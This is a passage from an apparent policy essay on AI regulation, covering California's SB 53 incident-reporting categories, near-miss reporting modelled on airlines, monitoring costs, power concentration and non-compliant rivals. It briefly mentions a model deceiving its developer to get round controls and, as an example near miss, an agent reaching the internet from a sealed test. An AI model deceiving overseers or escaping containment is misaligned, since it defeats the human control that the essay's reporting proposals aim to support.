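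California's rules miss many such cases. Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but three of its four categories apply only if somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only under the fourth. Amodei's proposed duty to report serious incidents could have the same gap, depending on the law's definition of "serious".

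Airlines show that companies can learn from near misses in recognised categories, so a regulator could begin by defining such categories for AI, for example an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test. It should not punish companies just for reporting many near misses, because the company with the most reports may be the one looking hardest for them.

### Cost, power and rivals who refuse

The remedies take money and time. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and its stricter security has delayed research. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. A large company can absorb this more easily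 than a small one, which is a good argument for limiting the strictest rules to frontier developers, as Amodei proposes, and for spending more on a large step in capability than on a minor update.

Rules that slow public access can also leave a few companies, their chosen partners and the government with abilities that nobody else has. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing AI Futures* that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic structure of society. It also rejected a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions. Staged access concentrates these abilities further if the first users are always the same large firms. A regulator that can block one company's model can also favour another's. Published criteria, a right of appeal and time limits on restricted access would reduce these dangers. Rules on internal use would reduce them further, because they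 restrain the company as well as the public.

Competitors who don't comply are a harder problem, because a voluntary limit gives an advantage to whoever ignores it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's first essay won support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Amodei would make the rules compulsory for American developers and keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

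Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It might agree on common tests sooner than Congress or an international body could, but its founders would be setting standards for their own models.
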